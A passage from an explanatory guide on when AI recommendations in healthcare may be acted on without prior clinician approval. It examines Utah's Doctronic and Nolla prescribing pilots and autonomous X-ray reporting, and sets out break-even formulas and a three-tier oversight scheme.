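Questionnaires about staff attitudes could help explain the results. *Validation of Two Instruments for the Measurement of Dehumanization and Self-Dehumanization* covers the tendency of people under stress to see themselves, as well as others, as less than human. If a ward's approvers begin to describe themselves as parts of a machine, managers should look at the approvers' workload before blaming the problem on their manners.

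Safety and patients' experience may sometimes move in opposite directions. Suppose that errors on a ward fall from 12 to 8 per 1,000 decisions after the hospital moves approval to a remote team, while the share of patients who feel they had a say falls from 60% to 40%. For each error avoided, 50 more patients would feel that they had no say. Most people would probably accept that if the errors were fatal overdoses, but not if they were discharge letters with the wrong date. The hospital may be able to avoid the choice by giving a nurse on the ward time to talk to each patient before the remote team decides.

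## When may an AI recommendation be acted on without approval first?

An organisation can reasonably let software act without approval when a mistake would do little harm, or when staff could find and reverse it before it did much harm. A few systems already act without approval, with other safeguards instead.

### Narrow tasks and bounded actions

An automated insulin pump reads a glucose sensor and can change the dose every few minutes, so no doctor could approve each change. Instead, a clinician sets up the pump for the patient beforehand, in effect approving the settings rather than the doses. The pump also limits how much insulin it can deliver.

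Software that screens people with diabetes for eye disease examines photographs of the retina and recommends either seeing an eye specialist or coming back later for another test. If the photographs are too poor to read, it gives no result, and the clinic has to retake them or refer the patient. The software never treats anyone, so the worst it can do is miss disease or send a healthy person to a specialist.

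Chest X-rays are a harder case because they can show so many different problems. *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence*, a British paper, proposes letting software report the normal ones by itself while radiologists read the rest. The doctor who ordered the X-ray could still ask a radiologist to look at it. The proposal is mainly meant to reduce delays, since about 330,000 X-rays in the UK have waited more than 30 days for a report.

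*Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects*, a review, found that software could sort an average of 42.3% of X-rays without a radiologist, and 54.8% in one real-world sample of more than half a million. The review reports that the software detected 97.8% of abnormal X-rays on average, compared with 53.6% to 95.5% for radiologists, depending on their experience and the type of abnormality.

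Those figures are encouraging, but if 400 of every 1,000 X-rays are abnormal, software that detects 97.8% of them would miss about nine. Those nine patients would get a normal report that no radiologist had checked. The option to request a second look helps only if the patient's doctor has some other reason to doubt the report. Lowering the software's threshold for flagging an X-ray as abnormal would catch more of the nine but also cause more false alarms.

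### Utah's prescription renewals

In January 2026, Utah announced that it would let software from the company Doctronic renew prescriptions for chronic conditions. State and federal law don't ordinarily allow this. KUER's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that Utah waived its requirements and that the FDA has signalled it doesn't plan to intervene.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which both sides signed despite its title, sets out the procedure:

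1. The patient proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or an old prescription label.
2. The software checks the prescription against Surescripts, a national network that holds records of dispensed drugs. If it finds a newer prescription with a different dose, a doctor takes over.
3. The software asks whether the drug is working, and about side effects, allergies, other medicines, recent illness and any blood tests that were due.
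4. If the answers fit clinical guidelines, it sends a 30-, 60- or 90-day renewal to the pharmacy. If they don't, it passes the case to a doctor.

The software can't start a new drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance such as an opioid. Pharmacists can see that a renewal came from an AI system, and they or the patient can ask for a doctor to review it.

Utah planned to remove the doctor's approval in stages. A doctor must approve every prescription renewal for the first 250 patients before it goes to the pharmacy. For the next 1,000 patients, the software may issue renewals without prior approval, and doctors check all of them afterward. After that, doctors check 5–10% of renewals each month.

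Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026) and Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* repeated a Politico report that doctors would review the first 250 prescriptions in each class of drug. The agreement's first stage requires doctors to review renewals for only 250 patients in total, across a list of about 190 drugs, or little more than one patient per drug. Some patients will renew several drugs, but common ones such as statins will probably make up much of the total, so doctors could finish this stage without reviewing any renewals of some drugs on the list.

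The agreement also names several things to measure before the pilot moves on, such as how often doctors agree with the software, but it doesn't set a pass mark for any of them.

### The first results

In May, the state published results from the first five months. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, the software recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctor agreed with 91% of those recommendations. For the rest, the doctor wanted more information, and a second doctor reviewed the case. At least one of the two doctors thought the renewal was appropriate 97% of the time.

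For every 1,000 requests, the software recommended renewing 720, and neither doctor was satisfied with about 22 of those recommendations. It passed the other 280 to a doctor, and doctors thought it had been too cautious in about 87 of them.

Slides from the State of Utah also report that doctors agreed with the software as often as they agreed with one another. That is a fair standard for a task on which doctors differ. But the reviewers worked for Doctronic and judged each case on the information its software had gathered. If the software failed to ask about a recent fall, both doctors could wrongly agree with its recommendation. The state has since begun an independent evaluation.

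The pilot's safety record is also weak evidence about the software alone, because doctors were approving every renewal at the time. After about three months, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy said on its *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page that nobody had reported a serious safety incident, and that no disagreement between doctors and the software had involved more than a "minor-to-moderate risk". The office also said that it didn't yet have robust evidence of benefits.

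Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals. That might spare patients some unnecessary appointments, but it would also change the software the doctors had tested, and the additional approvals would come from cases it previously treated as doubtful. The state seems aware of the danger. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* quotes it as saying "we aren't rushing to see that happen".

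Seven months after its launch, the best-known American pilot of AI prescribing without a doctor was still in its first stage, which required approval before anyone acted on the AI's recommendations.

### Objections to the pilot

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026), which learned of the agreement only once the system was live, called on the state to suspend the pilot immediately. It mainly objected that each renewal is a chance to adjust the dose, notice a side effect or stop a drug that no longer helps, so renewing a prescription isn't clerical work. Patients who keep renewing without these checks may stay on the wrong treatment for years. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer group, backed the call for suspension, and the American College of Physicians (2026) asked the board to press for strong safeguards.

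The next day, the state refused to stop the pilot. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) argued that the pilot was safe because a doctor reviewed every renewal. This was a good reason not to stop the pilot that week, but it doesn't answer the board's objection to renewals without a doctor, because the pilot is meant to remove that review.

Another dispute is about what patient information the software has. Surescripts shows which drugs a patient has collected, but not their kidney test results or a hospital letter saying a doctor stopped the drug last week. In its *Policy Memorandum* (2026), Utah's AI office replied that ordinary renewals are often no better informed. A covering doctor may work through a queue of requests with little individual review, and the state's pharmacists can already give a 30-day emergency refill without asking the prescriber.

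The comparison is reasonable, since the alternative to the software is a busy doctor or no renewal. The memorandum cites an estimate that 22.1% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider. But it also says a full record matters most in chronic disease, which is what Doctronic treats. The office recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to share their records or have a free video appointment, and note the reason if they decline.

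The memorandum is less convincing about the list of drugs. It says the list leaves out drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring, but then proposes requiring blood tests for several drugs on it, including chlorthalidone, a diuretic, and the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban. It also proposes removing flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeats. "Routine renewals" evidently include both vitamin tablets and drugs that might cause a fatal bleed, and the two need different rules.

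### Who answers when nobody approved?

If no expert approves a recommendation, the patient needs someone else to hold responsible. Becker's Hospital Review reports that Doctronic has malpractice insurance that holds its software to the same standard as a physician. Doctronic therefore appears to accept liability, which would be a strong safeguard because the company would pay for its own mistakes.

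The state's memorandum found, however, that the company's terms of service said Doctronic "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and limited damages to $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. At the $4 per renewal that Becker's Hospital Review reports, most patients could have claimed no more than $200. The state proposed deleting the malpractice clause and lifting the cap for renewals, and its later slides list changes to the terms among the pilot's improvements. Any hospital that buys software because the maker is insured should also read the terms of service.

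The agreement preserves patients' right to sue, but it protects clinicians whose only involvement is being the named prescriber from professional discipline. A prescription can therefore name a doctor who has never seen the request.

### Acne creams

In October 2026, Utah allowed a company called Nolla Health to go further and let software write new prescriptions. The risk is smaller, however, because the software can choose only from eight acne treatments that patients put on their skin. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026) describes a similar plan for withdrawing the doctor:

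| | Doctronic: renewals | Nolla: acne |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor approves before issue | First 250 patients | First 100 patients |
| Doctor reviews every case after issue | Next 1,000 patients | Next 400 patients, weekly |
| Doctor checks a sample | 5–10% a month | At least 10% a month |
| Serious error rate that stage one could miss | Up to about 1.2% | Up to about 3% |

The last row uses a standard rule of thumb that if reviewers find no serious errors in *n* cases, the true rate is probably below 3/*n*. This assumes they would notice every error. If they notice only half, the limits double to 2.4% and 6%. A test of only a hundred patients may be enough for a cream whose most likely side effects are redness and peeling, but it would be far too small for a blood thinner.

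Utah seems to have learned from the first pilot. Nolla met the licensing board before launching, and a physician the board chose will oversee the reviews. Another company, August AI, will renew prescriptions from a list that grades drugs by risk, according to FOX 13's *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*. HealthDay reports that August AI needs regulators' written approval before it reduces human oversight. Requiring this approval is a better test than a count of patients, provided that the regulators refuse it when the results are poor.

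### A break-even rule

Approval protects patients from some errors, but it also delays good decisions, blocks some of them and uses up staff time. It is worth requiring when

*e* × *d* × *H* > (1 − *e*) × *f* × *L* + *c* + *D*

As before, *e* is the share of recommendations that are wrong, *d* the share of wrong recommendations that reviewers catch, and *f* the share of right ones that they refuse. *H* is the harm a wrong action would do, *L* the loss when a reviewer refuses a right one, *c* the value of the reviewer's time, and *D* the average harm from waiting. *H*, *L*, *c* and *D* must all be in the same unit, which here is the value of one minute of a reviewer's time.

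The numbers below are illustrative. Both cases assume that the software is wrong 2% of the time and that reviewers catch half of its errors and reject 10% of its correct recommendations.

| | Renewing a blood pressure tablet | Stopping a cancer drug |
|---|---|---|
| *H*, harm of a wrong action | 200 | 50,000 |
| *L*, loss from refusing a right one | 20 | 1,000 |
| *c*, reviewer's time | 3 | 20 |
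| *D*, harm of delay | 1 | 50 |
| Harm that approval prevents | 2 | 500 |
| Cost of approval | about 6 | 168 |

Approval costs about three times what it saves for the blood pressure tablet, but about a third of what it saves for the cancer drug. The software performs equally well in both cases, as do the reviewers, so the whole difference comes from the stakes and the costs of review.

For the tablet, approval would be worthwhile if the harm, *H*, were above about 600. The harm from wrongly renewing a blood thinner could easily exceed that, so a hospital should do the calculation separately for each type of drug rather than once for all renewals.

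In the cancer example, the burden of approval would outweigh its benefit if reviewers caught fewer than about 17% of the errors. That would not justify letting the software stop people's cancer treatment unsupervised, because the rule compares approval only with no approval and leaves out the option of not using the software. When the harm is large and the review is poor, the hospital should improve the review or leave the decision to the oncologist.

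### What the rule leaves out

An overall error rate can hide unfairness between groups of patients. Suppose the software is wrong for 11% of patients in a minority that makes up a tenth of the total, and for 1% of everyone else. The overall error rate is still 2%, so approval still looks wasteful for blood pressure tablets. For the minority alone, though, approval would prevent 11 units of harm and impose a burden of about 6. The hospital should therefore do this calculation for each group it can identify, although some groups will be too small to measure.

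Consent is also missing. Some patients would accept a higher risk of error to get their tablets without waiting, and others want a doctor regardless of the statistics. Doctronic has to tell patients they are dealing with AI and let them ask for a doctor at any point. This respects both choices as long as a doctor is available and affordable.

The formula includes a conversation only as minutes spent. The 84-year-old with the broken hip would want someone to talk to her before she moved to a nursing home, even if the conversation never changed the decision. A hospital could assign a value to that and add it to the left-hand side, but the number would be made up. It seems more honest to choose, separately from the formula, which decisions people should always hear from another person.

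### When review can wait until afterwards

Staff can also review every case after the software has acted. This removes the delay, but some harm may happen before the review. Let *s* be the share of the harm that staff could no longer prevent by then. If reviewers work equally well before and after, and reversing a right decision costs about as much as refusing it, approving first is better when

*e* × *d* × *s* × *H* > *D*

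Suppose a doctor checks AI-recommended renewals of blood pressure prescriptions the next day, when 5% of the possible harm can no longer be prevented. Approving them first would prevent only 0.1 more units of harm, while the delay would cause 1 unit, so the review can wait. If cancer drugs were reviewed weekly, and a fifth of the possible harm could no longer be prevented by then, approving them first would prevent 100 more units of harm and the delay would cause 50, so it would be better to approve them first.

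A same-day review of the cancer decision might pass this test. But by then the patient may already have received a message saying that her treatment is over, and the message can't be taken back.

The calculation also assumes that staff can reverse the action. For example, if a patient has already collected a 90-day supply of tablets, staff have to reach them by phone. The hospital should test whether staff can do this, using patients' real phone numbers, before relying on it.

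### Three tiers

A hospital could use these rules to sort its tasks into three tiers. It should sort tasks rather than whole systems, because the same software might handle antihistamine renewals in the lowest tier and blood thinner renewals in the highest.

| Tier | Suitable tasks | Evidence needed to move a task here | Event that moves it back up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve first | Anything new, and anything whose harm is serious and hard to undo | None, because every task starts here | Not applicable |
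| Act, then review every case | Harm builds slowly, and staff can reach the patient in time | Serious errors below a limit set in advance, for each type of drug and group of patients; a successful test of reversing an action | A serious injury, a missed review deadline, or a change to the software or its uses |
| Act and sample | Little harm even if nobody notices the error | Later reviews almost never change anything; an outside evaluator agrees; patients do no worse | Any of the above, or more errors, complaints or pharmacists' queries than the limit allows |

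A hospital has to set its limit on serious errors before it measures them, because once it has paid for the software it will be tempted to accept whatever rate it finds. If the limit is one serious error in 1,000 cases, the hospital needs to review about 3,000 cases without finding one, or 6,000 if reviewers notice only half of such errors. Collecting that many cases could take decades for a drug that 20 patients take. Such drugs should stay in the top tier, where they add little work because so few patients take them.

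A task should go back to needing approval first when the software changes, even if nothing has gone wrong. According to TechTarget, Michelle Mello of Stanford warned in *JAMA Health Forum* about "scope creep", in which a company alters an accepted product without the scrutiny it first received. A new underlying model should bring back prior approval, and so should tuning that makes the software less cautious, but a trivial change such as a new font needn't.

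Checking only a sample of decisions protects few individual patients, and it can be slow to reveal a problem. If the software issues 1,000 prescription renewals a month and 1% are wrong, a random 5% sample would miss all of the errors in about 60% of months. It would be better to check a larger share of renewals for new drugs, older patients and cases near the software's threshold, and to treat a pharmacist's query as a warning.

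The hospital also needs enough staff to go back to requiring approval first for a task if something goes wrong. If it has let its reviewers go, it can only switch the software off, and managers may hesitate to do that when nobody is left to do the work by hand.

### Refusing care and granting it

Refusals usually belong in a higher tier than approvals, partly because of *D*, the harm from delay in the break-even rule. *D* is zero for a cut in home care, because the person keeps their current hours until a reviewer decides, but it isn't zero for an increase.

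Mistaken approvals are also easier to find than mistaken refusals. If an insurer wrongly approves an operation, the surgeon can still decide against it, but a patient who is wrongly refused may never appeal. An insurer that measured errors by counting successful appeals would therefore overestimate the accuracy of its refusals. Before moving refusals down a tier, it would have to contact a sample of the people it had refused and find out what happened to them.

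Financial incentives have the same effect. A wrongful refusal saves the insurer or council money, so its finance department won't look for it, though it may well look for wrongful approvals.

Utah's agreement mostly follows this pattern. The software will be able to renew a prescription alone, but it must pass the case to a doctor if there is clinical doubt. When an Axios reporter asked for a renewal, the system refused and transferred the reporter to a video chat with a doctor. But if the software can't match the patient to the prescription or read its details, it displays an apology and an email address for technical support, so somebody with a smudged label could run out of tablets without any clinician knowing.

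The pattern has exceptions, because granting a request can be more dangerous than delaying or refusing it. A patient who gets flecainide when they shouldn't may be worse off than one who has to wait for a doctor. The number of people who must still agree after the software approves a request also matters. After an insurer's software approves an operation, the surgeon and patient must still agree to it, whereas after Doctronic renews a prescription, only the pharmacist must.

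In home care, an agency could let AI-recommended increases in hours take effect at once and review them within two weeks. If an increase from 14 hours a week to 20 turned out to be wrong, the agency would have paid for at most 12 unnecessary hours. But the client may have come to depend on the extra help by then, so a social worker should have to approve taking it away, as with any other cut.
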